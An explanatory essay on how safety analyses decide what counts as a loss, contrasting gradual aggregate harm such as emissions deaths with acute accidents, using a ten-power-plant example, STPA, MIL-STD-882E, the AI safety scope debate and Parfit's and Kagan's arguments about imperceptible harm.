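# Gradual aggregate harm and accidents: what should count as failure in a safety analysis

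## What gradual aggregate harm is and how it differs from an accident

Gradual aggregate harm is harm that is serious in total but arrives in small amounts, over a long time, across many people or from many sources. Air pollution is a familiar example. On any one day, smoke from a power plant has no effect that a doctor could detect in any one resident, but over the years it shortens some residents' lives. An acute accident, such as an explosion at the same plant, is an unplanned event, limited in time and place, that injures or kills people or destroys something of value.

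A safety analysis helps an operator or a regulator decide whether a system is safe enough to build or keep running. The people who write it must choose at the start which outcomes count as failure, and that choice can determine the verdict before anyone inspects the system. If they list only accidents, a plant that never explodes counts as safe regardless of what its chimney emits, but the same plant may fail if they also list gradual aggregate harm.

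AI systems raise the same question. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers, its users or the people it affects want. Suppose an AI system runs a power plant for decades without an incident, but the plant's smoke kills a couple of people in the region each year. Whether that record is evidence for or against misalignment depends partly on whether those deaths count as failures or as a normal side effect of generating electricity.

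### Harm, hazard and exposure

Something harms a person when it leaves them worse off than they would be under a baseline, the state of affairs chosen for comparison. A resident who breathes a power plant's smoke is worse off than if the plant emitted nothing, but may be better off than if the town had no electricity or still had the dirtier plant that stood there before. These comparisons can all be true at once, so an analyst who doesn't state the baseline can conclude either that the plant harms the resident or that it doesn't.

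A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss when conditions are unfavourable, and a loss is an outcome that the analysts set out to prevent. Excess pressure in a boiler is a hazard, and the loss is the death of a worker standing nearby when the boiler bursts. The definition fits accidents more easily than pollution, because excess pressure is a departure from normal running and a smoking chimney usually is not. But the definition does not require such a departure, so a plant that emits at its usual rate, with people living downwind, is in a hazardous state for every hour it operates.

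Exposure is how much of something harmful reaches a person and for how long. Smoke that blows out to sea exposes nobody on land. In gradual harm, exposure takes the place of an accident's triggering event, so investigators study a quantity that builds up over time rather than reconstruct a single moment.

A statistical death is a death known to result from a rise in risk across a population, though nobody can say whose death it is. Epidemiologists infer such deaths by comparing groups with more and less exposure to a hazard. If the inference is right, particular people have died who would otherwise have lived longer, even though the word "statistical" can make their deaths sound hypothetical.

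### An example with ten power plants

The following case is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. Ten identical power plants serve a region of 2 million people, of whom 20,000 die each year from all causes. A different operator owns each plant and runs it with its own AI controller.

Each plant has a 1 in 100 chance per year of an explosion that kills 10 people. One plant causes 0.1 expected accident deaths a year (1/100 × 10), and the ten together cause 1. The plants also emit pollution as they run. Compared with the same region without the emissions, each resident's risk of dying in a given year is higher by 1 in 100,000. Across 2 million residents, that comes to 20 deaths a year, or 2 per plant.

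An analyst who counts only explosions would report 0.1 expected deaths a year for each plant, while one who also counts emissions would report 2.1. If a regulator set a limit between those two figures, each plant would meet it under the first analysis and exceed it under the second.

The two kinds of death would also look very different to someone living in the region. No plant explodes in about nine years out of ten, and a little over a third of all decades would pass without an explosion. The accident record for such a decade would be perfect, but the expected toll from emissions would still be 200 deaths. No resident could notice the added risk, because emissions raise the chance of dying within the year from 1,000 to 1,001 in 100,000. Each plant contributes a tenth of that increase, or one in a million. The increase wouldn't be detectable in the region's death register either, because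 the yearly total of about 20,000 varies by more than 20 through chance alone.

### How the two compare in real workplaces

In the example, gradual harm outweighs accidents by 20 to 1. Figures for deaths from work give a ratio of the same order.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, recorded 126 worker deaths from accidents in 2025/26, a provisional figure that excludes deaths from disease (HSE, 2026). HSE separately estimates that past exposures at work lead to 11,000 deaths from lung disease each year, about 87 times as many. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways, accounts for 35% of these deaths. Most of the others are from lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos.

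The ratio of 87 is too high for British workplaces today. Occupational lung diseases take a long time to develop, so current deaths reflect past conditions, and many people now dying of mesothelioma breathed in the asbestos before the 1980s. A fairer comparison would set the disease deaths against accidental deaths from the period when the workers were exposed. Accidents killed 495 workers in 1981, and the 11,000 disease deaths are still about 22 times that. This comparison is also rough, because the exposures behind today's deaths were spread over several decades.

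Employers and inspectors know who the 126 were, but most of the 11,000 are statistical deaths. Smokers who never worked with dust also get lung cancer and obstructive lung disease, and a doctor often can't tell whether dust or smoking caused a given patient's illness. Mesothelioma is the exception, because it is so closely tied to asbestos that HSE can count the cases. It counted 2,146 deaths in 2024, which alone is 17 times the accident toll.

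Official totals can easily leave out slow harm even when officials know about it. Ingham (2026), in *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year*, reports HSE's estimate of the annual cost of harm at work, 72% of which comes from new cases of ill health. HSE's cost model excludes illnesses with a long latency, such as cancer, even though cancers make up more than 60% of the 11,000 lung disease deaths.

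Worldwide, the gap is narrower. *Global-, regional- and country-level estimates of the work-related burden of diseases* (2023) puts work-related deaths in 2019 at 2.9 million, with 2.58 million from disease and 0.32 million from injuries, or about 8 to 1. The researchers took published estimates of how much each workplace risk raises the rate of each disease and applied them to 181 countries. The disease total depends on which risks are included, far more than a count of accidents does, so it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, though it would have to be about eight times too high for injuries to have caused as many deaths.

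### Social murder, structural violence, slow violence

The complaint that people overlook this sort of harm is much older than modern safety engineering. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), the German socialist Friedrich Engels took up the phrase "social murder", which the workers' press already used, and tried to show that it was literally accurate. He argued that injuring someone who then dies is manslaughter, and that it is murder if the attacker knew the injury would be fatal. English society, he said, had knowingly placed thousands of workers in conditions that were bound to kill them early, and had left those conditions in place. Engels concluded that this was murder too, even though "no man sees the murderer" and each death seems natural.

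Engels therefore has to prove that the conditions kill and that society knows they do. He promised to cite official documents and reports of Parliament as evidence that society knows. To show that the conditions kill, he relied partly on death rates. About one person in 45 died each year in England and Wales as a whole, against one in 33 in Manchester with its neighbours Chorlton and Salford, an excess of roughly 8 deaths per 1,000 people over the national average. The comparison is crude, since towns differ from the rest of the country in the ages of their people and in who moves there, but the reasoning is recognisably that of a modern estimate of statistical deaths. His conclusion that these deaths are murder is harder to accept, because it treats a whole society as something that can know about harm and permit it in the way that one attacker can.

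In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung defined violence as whatever causes the gap between people's actual physical and mental condition and the condition they could be in. He called violence personal when someone commits it and structural when no such actor exists. His example of personal violence was a husband beating his wife, and his example of structural violence was a million husbands keeping a million wives in ignorance.

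This definition depends on the baseline, or what "could be" means. Galtung set it at whatever is possible with the knowledge and resources of the time. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was probably unavoidable and so was not violence, but one in 1969 was, given the medicine then available. For the ten power plants, this baseline counts an emissions death only if somebody could have prevented it, say with a filter that the operators could afford. But it also counts any of the region's other 20,000 deaths that better hospitals or housing would have prevented, even though those have nothing to do with the plants. That breadth may be welcome when criticising a society, but judging a single plant requires a narrower baseline.

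Galtung also explained why structural violence escapes notice. Judaeo-Christian ethics and Roman law tie guilt more to intention than to consequences, so an ethics aimed at intended violence ends up "catching the small fry and letting the big fish loose". But he warned against attending only to structural violence, and wanted action against both kinds. Critics of his broad use of "violence" include the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, in a 2008 book. *Structural Violence*, a paper written in reply, defends Galtung against each of Coady's objections. A safety analyst doesn't need to settle this dispute, because whether 20 deaths a year belong in the analysis doesn't depend on whether "violence" is the right name for them.

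In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon shifted the emphasis to time. He uses "slow violence" for destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, with delayed and dispersed effects, and that people typically don't regard as violence. *Rob Nixon*, a short guide to the book from Western Norway University of Applied Sciences, traces the concept to Galtung. Nixon focuses on who bears the harm and how little they count. He begins with the economist Lawrence Summers's proposal to shift pollution from rich countries to Africa, and objects that it discounted the Africans who would receive it as political agents, as long-term casualties and as people with environmental concerns of their own. The claim about casualties is the one that applies to safety analysis, because if a harm takes decades to appear, the people who will suffer it are easy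 to leave out when somebody else is making the decision.

### Slow, widespread, and from many hands

Engels described London's air as fouled by 250,000 fires and two and a half million pairs of lungs crowded into an area three to four miles square. (He blamed a lack of oxygen, but later scientists would point to soot and sulphur.) The harm arrived slowly, had many contributors, and was spread over many victims. Each of these features can occur without the other two, but writers tend to treat them as a single property because pollution so often combines them.

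Harm can arrive slowly even when it has only one victim and one source. Engels also describes Godfrey's Cordial, an opium-based syrup that women who minded children at home gave to infants to keep them quiet. The doses went up as a child grew used to the drug, and these children usually died before the age of two. Each infant's harm built up over repeated doses from one person. Harm can also be delayed without building up, as when a brief exposure causes a disease decades later.

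In 1984, toxic gas leaked from the Union Carbide factory in the Indian city of Bhopal and killed thousands. This was an acute accident, but Western Norway University of Applied Sciences lists it among Nixon's examples of slow violence, because the pollution will go on affecting the inhabitants for decades. One event can be both an accident and a source of gradual harm, so an analyst who classifies Bhopal only as an accident misses part of the harm.

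A harm with many contributors can be sudden and fall on a single person. Suppose several hundred households switch on electric heaters within the same few minutes on a freezing evening. The local line fails, and a patient whose ventilator runs off the mains dies. No household did anything unusual, and no single heater would have overloaded the line.

The ten power plants have all three features, and changing one feature at a time shows what each contributes. If a single operator ran all the plants, nobody could say that their own share was only 2 deaths out of 20,000, though the deaths would still be slow and anonymous. If the emissions settled on one village of 2,000 people instead of the whole region and still caused 20 deaths a year, each villager's yearly risk of dying would double from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, and the village doctor would see about 40 deaths a year instead of 20. If the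 20 people died together on one afternoon each year, newspapers would call it a disaster and demand an inquiry. The number of deaths is the same in every version, but each change affects who would notice them and whom they would hold responsible.

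## Deciding what a safety analysis counts as a loss

A hazard analysis is a study of how a system could cause harm, ideally done before the system is built. It begins with a list of losses. Every later step refers back to this list, so if it leaves out deaths from emissions, analysts are unlikely to add them later.

Listing the losses is an explicit first step in STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed this method for complex systems that rely on software, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain it in a handbook for practitioners. After listing the losses, the analysts list the hazards that could lead to them. Next they draw the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller (a person or a computer program) gives commands and receives measurements. For each command, they ask when a hazard could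 result from leaving it out, giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or keeping it up for too long. Finally, they look for reasons why the controller might do any of this, such as a faulty sensor or a mistaken specification.

Leveson and Thomas define a loss broadly, as something that "involves something of value to stakeholders". Their examples include death, injury, property damage, environmental pollution, a damaged reputation and leaked data. Anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable can count. To list the losses, analysts name the stakeholders, ask what each values, and turn each answer into a loss. For example, a power company values generating electricity, so "loss of power generation" is a loss.

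The result depends on whom the analysts think to ask. Leveson and Thomas give users, producers, customers and operators as examples of stakeholders. People who live downwind of a power plant may well be its customers, but an analyst who asks what customers want from the plant will probably write down "electricity". The method allows the analyst to add residents as a separate group and ask about their health, but doesn't require it, and people who won't fall ill for decades are easy to forget.

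A good list of losses can include harms well beyond damage to the system being analysed. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) reproduces a list for a spacecraft sent to explore an icy moon. It includes the death of any organisms living on the moon, if microbes from Earth contaminate it, and the failure of another mission's research. The spacecraft could cause that failure even if nothing on board broke, by taking up too much time on the antennas that all missions share.

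### Why routine emissions slip through

In the same book's glossary, Leveson defines an accident as an "undesired and unplanned event" that results in a loss, with environmental pollution among the losses. The smoke from the ten power plants is pollution, but it fits this definition poorly because the operators plan to emit it whenever they run the plants, and the emissions continue for years without anything an observer would call an event. An analyst who takes the definition literally will list "environmental pollution" as a loss, look only for unplanned events that could cause it, such as a burst pipe or a broken filter, and miss the routine emissions.

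Elsewhere in the book, Leveson writes "undesired *or* unplanned event". Under that wording, emissions that nobody wants could count even though the operators planned them. Leveson probably didn't intend the difference, and it would be odd if the choice between "and" and "or" decided whether 20 deaths a year count. "And" seems to be her usual choice, since it also appears in her slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, and in a 1995 definition that the computer scientist Peter Ladkin quotes. The 1995 version adds that an unplanned event is "not necessarily unexpected". The explosions therefore still count, even though the operators know that each plant has a 1 in 100 chance of one every year, but the emissions don't, because the operators plan them as well as expect them.

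Under Leveson's definition, the event is what *results in* the loss, so it has to come before the death. Here that event is the smoke, which the operators plan, even though they don't plan the deaths.

Some definitions of an accident exclude gradual harm. Fraunhofer's *Accident*, a web page that collects definitions, includes one from a 2004 European railway directive, which defines an accident as an "unwanted or unintended sudden event", or a chain of such events, with harmful consequences.

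In STPA, analysts list losses rather than accidents, which avoids part of this problem. The first loss in Leveson and Thomas's sample list is "Loss of life or injury to people", with no condition on how the people die. But the problem returns when analysts identify hazards. Leveson and Thomas say hazards should be states that the system should never enter, which excludes any state it "must normally be in to accomplish its goals". For example, an aircraft in flight could crash, but aircraft have to fly, so the hazard is flying too close to another aircraft rather than flight itself. An analyst might conclude that a power plant's smoke is also unavoidable and leave it off the list of hazards.

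Power plants must burn fuel to generate electricity, but they may be able to emit less by using a filter or a cleaner fuel. The analyst can therefore treat burning fuel as normal, and exposing residents to more than a set amount of pollution as the hazard. Someone then has to choose that amount, just as aviation authorities had to choose a minimum distance between aircraft.

Small differences in how a hazard is worded can also change what an analysis covers. One of Leveson and Thomas's sample hazards is "Nuclear power plant releases dangerous materials", which covers routine releases as well as leaks. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives the example of an "uncontrolled release of chemicals or toxins" at a chemical plant. Emissions from a working chimney are controlled, so an analyst who copied the newer wording would miss them.

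STPA is still better suited to gradual harm than many older methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for example, engineers look for deviations from intended operation, and a plant that emits exactly what its designers expected has not deviated. Leveson argues that many losses now occur when every part of a system works as its designers intended. She has software and complex machinery in mind, but the description also fits emissions.

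### The American military standard

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually cited as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how military programmes should identify and rate the risks of their equipment. It has been amended once, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cites it.

The standard's 2012 text defines a "mishap", its word for an accident, as an "event or series of events" that results in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. This definition covers gradual harm more readily than Leveson's does, because a series of events can last for years, and occupational illness often takes that long to develop. "Unintentional" describes the death, not the event, so deaths from planned emissions count as long as the operators didn't mean to kill anyone. A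 final sentence adds that mishaps include "negative environmental impacts from planned events".

The definition of a hazard is narrower, covering only conditions that could lead to an "unplanned event or series of events". According to *MIL-STD-882E*, a set of slides about the new definitions (Rodriguez, 2012), the drafters added "unplanned" to emphasise that mishaps are typically not planned, and added the sentence about planned events so that environmental specialists could use the standard to assess risk. With both changes, deaths from emissions fit the definition of a mishap, but on a strict reading no hazard can lead to them. The sentence on planned events doesn't settle the matter, because the department defines an environmental impact as a harmful change to the environment, which plainly covers dirty air but less clearly covers the death of someone who breathes it.

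Once a programme has identified a hazard, it rates the worst mishap the hazard could cause on the following scale. A mishap belongs in a category if it has any one of the results in that row.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
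| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or occupational illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or occupational illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | Injury or occupational illness that costs no working days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

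The programme then chooses a probability level, from Frequent to Improbable, and looks up the combination in a matrix to get a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low.

In the running example, the rating depends on how the analyst words the loss. If the loss is "residents die from this plant's emissions", it happens about twice a year, so it is Catastrophic and Frequent, and the risk is High. If the loss is "a particular resident dies this year from this plant's emissions", the chance is one in a million, roughly where the department draws the line between Remote and Improbable, so the risk falls to Serious or Medium. If the loss is "a resident breathes a day's smoke", the severity is Negligible, and the matrix rates a Negligible loss no higher than Medium, however often it happens. The emissions are the same in all three cases, but dividing the loss by person or by day lowers the rating.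 To capture the emissions' full effect, the analyst has to word the loss for everyone exposed and for the whole period.

### Two lists for the same power plant

The table below shows two ways to start an analysis of one of the ten plants. The labels in brackets link each hazard to the losses it could cause, as Leveson and Thomas do.

| | A list that misses the emissions deaths | A list that catches them |
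|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | L-1: People die or suffer injury in an accident at the plant | L-1: People die or fall ill because of the plant, at once or after years of exposure, whether or not anyone can identify them |
| Pollution | L-2: An unplanned release pollutes the environment | L-2: A planned or unplanned release pollutes the environment |
| Electricity | L-3: The plant stops generating power | L-3: The plant stops generating power |
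| Explosion hazard | H-1: Pressure in the plant exceeds its design limit [L-1, L-3] | H-1: Pressure in the plant exceeds its design limit [L-1, L-3] |
| Pollution hazard | H-2: The plant releases toxic material in an uncontrolled way [L-1, L-2] | H-2: The plant's emissions over a year expose residents to more than a set amount [L-1, L-2] |
| Expected deaths counted per year | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The first list mentions pollution, and its wording is close to that of published definitions. But L-1 specifies an accident, and Leveson and Thomas advise against naming causes in a loss. Deleting "in an accident" would fix L-1, but the analysis would still miss the emissions because H-2 covers only uncontrolled releases. In the second list, "because of the plant" needs a baseline, which in this example is the same region without the emissions.

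The choice of list affects what the designers require of the plant's AI controller. In STPA, the analysts negate each hazard to get a requirement, so the second list requires yearly exposure to stay within the set amount. Suppose the controller can switch to a cheaper but dirtier fuel. Under the second list, a command to burn that fuel for too long is unsafe, because the analysts can trace it through H-2 to the deaths in L-1. Under the first list, the same command leads to none of the listed losses, so the controller is allowed to give it.

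Even with the second list, an analysis counts only 2 emissions deaths a year, because it covers only one plant. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing a system's boundary around what its designers can at least partly control. Each operator controls a single plant, so the smoke from the other nine is part of that plant's surroundings. To include all 20 deaths in one analysis, a regulator would have to draw the boundary around the whole region.

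An operator may have a good reason to prefer the shorter list. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which Leveson describes in *Engineering a Safer World*, covers only keeping a submarine's hull watertight and recovering from a flood. It deliberately leaves out fire, weapons, nuclear reactors and occupational health. The Navy set it up in 1963 after losing a submarine with 129 people on board, and had lost no certified submarine when Leveson wrote nearly fifty years later. She thinks the narrow focus made its strict rules easier to accept. But other Navy programmes handle the hazards SUBSAFE leaves out. The operators of the ten plants could make the same argument if an environmental regulator were already counting the emissions deaths. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to record any losses they deliberately exclude, which would at least make it clear that 0.1 deaths a year isn't the plant's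 full toll.

### The dispute over how far safety should reach

AI researchers disagree about how long the list of losses should be. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) start from the traditional view in safety engineering that the relevant harms are physical harms to people, property and the environment. They accept that this includes pollution, and they want to add psychological harm, meaning emotional or mental suffering or distress. This is a low threshold, but it wouldn't make every upsetting chatbot unsafe, because a system is unsafe only if the risk of harm is unacceptable. One of their arguments is that social media regulators have already taken this step. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, for instance, defines harm as "physical or psychological".

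Fearnley and colleagues would leave systemic harm out of safety analysis. They define it as widespread damage that extends beyond individuals to communities, social structures or ecosystems, such as racial bias in access to healthcare or the erosion of democratic norms. They argue that safety engineers have no workable way to identify, analyse or evaluate these risks, because the effects are indirect, take a long time to appear, and depend on politics, culture and the economy. They also worry that safety engineering would take on too much. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that a declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar point by asking readers to imagine the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, also being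 responsible for preventing discrimination at work.

Others want a much wider definition, and *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) quotes several of them. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote in *Science* that people who face no checks use digital technology to gain money and influence, damaging human rights, justice and democracy, and argued that AI safety has to include protecting those values. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked for an "expansive" definition that covers changes to society and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, counted systemic discrimination and effects on democracy among the properties relevant to safety.

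These passages make a good case that the harms are serious. Fearnley and colleagues don't deny this, but they place such harms under "ethical AI", a broader category that contains safe AI. The quoted passages don't explain how an analyst would estimate the harm or decide how much is acceptable, so they don't answer the practical objection.

Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has undergone concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual widening of concepts to do with harm. They take no side on whether a wider definition is an improvement. A concept can creep horizontally, to cover new kinds of thing, or vertically, to cover milder cases. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. It spread horizontally to adults at work and vertically to single or unintended acts. In AI, they find, "safety" has spread horizontally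 to systemic injustice and the risk of human extinction, and vertically to users' emotional wellbeing. The proposal in *Risk of What?* would be vertical creep by this standard, because its threshold for distress is low.

They see advantages and disadvantages in the change. A wider concept encourages developers to look for more of the harm they might cause and to state which harms they have considered. It has also led to quarrels within the field, and if every problem is a safety problem, the term "safety" stops being useful. None of this shows that the original boundary was right. A definition can widen because people have lost sight of its purpose or because it was too narrow.

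### The kind of harm and the way it arrives

Much of this dispute is about what kind of harm matters, so it doesn't apply to the power plant case. Emissions raise the separate question of how the harm arrives, as the following examples show.

| Kind of harm | Arrives suddenly | Builds up gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | An explosion kills 10 workers | Emissions kill 20 residents a year |
| Psychological | A chatbot tells a distressed user to die | A doctor burns out after months of seeing only difficult cases |
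| Social | A forged recording changes the result of an election | Hiring software slightly favours one group for years |

Counting the emissions deaths isn't concept creep in either of Haslam's directions, because death is neither a new kind of harm for safety engineers nor a mild one. A critic could still object that counting delayed deaths widens the concept in a third direction, time, since safety engineers have traditionally concentrated on harms that are "direct, immediate, and often physical", as Fearnley and Habli put it. But official bodies accepted slow harm well before the current debate about AI. The Department of Defense included occupational illness in 2012, and HSE counts deaths from exposures decades earlier among the harms of work.

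One reading of the practical objection to systemic harm is that the harm is slow and has many outside causes. On that reading, the objection also applies to occupational lung disease, which can take decades to appear and which smoking can also cause, yet HSE estimates those deaths. An inspector couldn't discover the emissions deaths by watching a plant for an afternoon, but that is a reason to study exposure over a longer period. Fearnley and colleagues presumably don't mean slowness alone, since that would rule out much of the pollution they accept as a safety matter.

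On the other reading, the objection is to the kind of harm. People disagree about what a fair hiring process or a healthy democracy looks like, and they have no agreed unit for measuring damage to either. This objection may be sound, but it doesn't apply to deaths. Fearnley and colleagues themselves point out that almost everyone agrees physical harm is bad. Counting slow deaths doesn't overload the discipline with new values either. Albergotti's comparison supports including them, since a worker who dies of dust disease has suffered physical harm at work.

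The definition of systemic harm causes some confusion, because pollution across a region is also widespread and affects whole communities. The definition makes more sense if it refers to damage to a society's institutions or structure that isn't simply the sum of harms to individuals. The 20 deaths are such a sum. Each of those residents would have lived longer without the emissions, and their deaths could occur without any damage to the region's institutions.

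Fearnley and colleagues also include a gradual harm, burnout, among their examples of psychological harm. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases attributes burnout to chronic stress at work. They discuss Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes the easy cases, clinicians may see only the difficult ones and burn out sooner. Burnout is awkward to analyse with the technique they suggest, a bow-tie diagram, because no single consultation is the accident. Analysts put an undesired event in the centre of the diagram, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The technique might still work if they put a level of exposure in the centre, such as three months of nothing but difficult cases, and the same change would let them use it for a power plant's emissions.

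The practical objection is strongest when social processes lead to physical harm. Suppose software for assessing benefit claims wrongly turns down some sick people, and a few of them die years later after going without care. These deaths are physical harm, just as deaths from emissions are, but their number depends on appeals, charities, family support and later changes in the law, which are much harder to model than the spread of smoke. An analyst can still list these deaths as losses. If no defensible estimate is possible, the analyst should say so beside the entry, because readers might take a blank to mean no deaths.

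## Whether a contribution too small to notice can be wrong

An operator may accept that deaths from emissions belong on the list of losses and still deny that it does anything wrong by running its own plant. No resident could notice what one plant adds to the risk, and if this plant stopped emitting, the other nine would still pollute the air. Each of the ten operators can give the same defence, and if it works for all of them, nobody has done anything wrong even though the emissions kill 20 people each year.

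Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem and also discuss it in connection with voting, eating meat and driving. Much of the debate goes back to "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

### Parfit's case for imperceptible harm

Parfit's list of mistakes includes ignoring tiny chances. He imagines nuclear engineers who disregard any chance of one in a million or less. Suppose each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With many components in many reactors, the engineers would soon run that risk a million times, and a catastrophe would probably follow. The same reasoning applies to the one-in-a-million risk from each power plant, because so many residents bear it every year.

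Another mistake is to ignore effects that nobody can perceive. Parfit first sets aside an easy case, in which a dose of radiation causes a cancer that kills someone many years later. Nobody may know the cause, but the harm is perceptible, as it is with deaths from emissions. The harder cases are acts whose effects the victims could never notice, and his best-known example is the Harmless Torturers.

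Parfit imagines 1,000 torturers who, in the Bad Old Days, each had one victim and turned a switch on that victim's machine 1,000 times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but all 1,000 together caused severe pain. The torturers then changed their method, and each now presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the 1,000 machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. If unnoticeable effects could never make an act wrong, none of these torturers would be acting wrongly, which Parfit finds absurd.

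His argument that imperceptible harms and benefits exist uses a kinder example. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, painfully thirsty. A thousand other people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and the men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint. Suppose 100 people have already contributed, and that from then on no man could notice a thousandth of a pint more. The argument runs as follows:

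1. Assume that someone's pain cannot get better or worse unless they could notice the change.
2. Then each man's pain when 101 people contribute is at least as bad as when 100 do, his pain with 102 is at least as bad as with 101, and so on up to 1,000.
3. Assume that "at least as bad as" is transitive: if X is at least as bad as Y, and Y is at least as bad as Z, then X is at least as bad as Z.
4. It follows that each man's pain after a full pint is at least as bad as after a tenth of a pint.

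That conclusion is plainly false, so one of the assumptions must be false too. Parfit keeps transitivity and rejects the assumption that pain can't change unnoticed. He argues that how bad a pain is depends on how much the person minds it, and that people can make small mistakes about how much they mind. Rejecting transitivity instead wouldn't excuse the torturers. It would mean that many acts can together make someone's pain much worse even though no single act makes it worse at all, and Parfit thinks each act could then be wrong because it belongs to that set.

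### Why Parfit stopped appealing to groups

In 1984, Parfit preferred to base his argument on sets of acts, because he thought fewer people would object. Suppose only one torturer comes to work, and natural causes have already put the victims in about as much pain as 500 turns of the switch would. He presses the button once. Parfit was inclined to think this wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed. He could condemn the torturers for what they do together when they all come to work, without settling the lone torturer's case.

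In an unfinished 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit abandons his view from four years earlier that we sometimes need to appeal to the combined effects of a group's acts. He writes that "the mistake was mine: we never need to appeal to these effects". He now thinks it is enough to ask what each act can be expected to do. One of his reasons is that it's hard to say who belongs to a harmful group without first asking whose acts have real effects.

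It also seems not to matter whether the rest of the harm comes from people. In the draft, a torturer's innocent nephew gets a turn to press the button. His uncle tells him that a short circuit caused by lightning has already half-primed the machines. If the uncle is lying and other torturers primed them, the nephew is acting as part of a group, but the effect on the victims is the same either way. Similarly, if the smoke from nine of the power plants came from a volcano instead, the tenth plant would do no less harm.

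The draft also includes an example closer to the plants, in which many drivers in a city like Los Angeles fail to repair the purifiers on their exhausts. Many people suffer as a result, though no driver makes a perceptible difference to anyone. Parfit thinks each driver acts wrongly because of the total harm that driver's own exhaust does across the city. Since people find it hard to take such scattered harm seriously, he suggests imagining the same amount of harm in concentrated form. He calls these matched cases Glover Pairs, after the philosopher Jonathan Glover.

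We can construct a Glover Pair for the ten plants. Suppose each plant's smoke settled on a separate district of 200,000 people, instead of spreading over all 2 million residents, and raised each person's yearly risk of death there by 1 in 100,000. Each resident would face the same risk as before, and each plant would still cause 2 deaths a year, but no operator could blame the other nine plants for the risk in its district.

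### Kagan's threshold argument

Shelly Kagan finds it hard to believe that pain can get worse without feeling any worse, and in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) he looks for an answer that doesn't need this claim. In one of his examples, thousands of factories have smokestacks so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule of toxin from any one factory. One molecule seems to make no difference to anyone's health, yet many people fall ill. Kagan suggests that there may be a threshold, so that most molecules do nothing but one of them triggers the illness.

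He works through the arithmetic with a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one more bird. In general, if every T-th act triggers a harm of size H:

Expected harm of one act = (1/T × H) + ((1 − 1/T) × 0) = H/T

This is also the average harm per act, since T acts together cause H. If the butcher ordered 100 chickens at a time, a customer would be less likely to trigger an order, but each order would be proportionally larger, so the expected effect would still be one chicken.

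Suppose the region's smoke worked in steps like this, with every fifth plant triggering 10 deaths a year. An operator who knew nothing else would have a 1 in 5 chance of causing 10 deaths a year, or 2 expected deaths. But the operators know that there are ten plants. If any one of them closed, only one complete group of five would be left, so each operator would make a difference of 10 deaths a year. With twelve plants, closing one would save nobody, because two complete groups would remain.

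Kagan recognises that the chance of doing harm is 1/T only for someone with no special information about the total. A purchase does harm only if the total is an exact multiple of T. If a customer somehow learned that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, buying the 67th would do no harm. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would then have no objection to it.

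Kagan argues that even the torturers, who seem not to face a threshold, must face one. A victim asked about his pain will report none with no switches on and agony with all 1,000 on. At some point his answer must change from one setting to the next, or he would still report no pain at the end. The change may be slight, such as reporting mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10, and he might miss it if he compared only those two settings. But at least one switch must make a difference to how he feels.

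### Harm without a trigger

The philosopher Julia Nefsky objects that some cases have no trigger. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, explains how this could be true of the torturers. Large increases in the electric current would make the pain worse and small ones wouldn't, with no exact point at which the pain changes. One switch would then have no chance of making the pain worse, so its expected harm would be zero. Nefsky argues in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that even if one more ordinary act raises the sea by a trillionth of a metre, it doesn't follow that the sea does any more damage.

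In a blog post, *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that Nefsky mistakes vague words for vague facts in many of her examples. There is no sharp line where something starts to "look red", or where a fish population loses its "healthy ability to replenish", but the shade or population still changes by definite amounts. Chappell also warns against confusing luck with indeterminacy. Chance events may affect how many fish a lake can lose before the population fails, but there is still a definite number, even if nobody can work it out.

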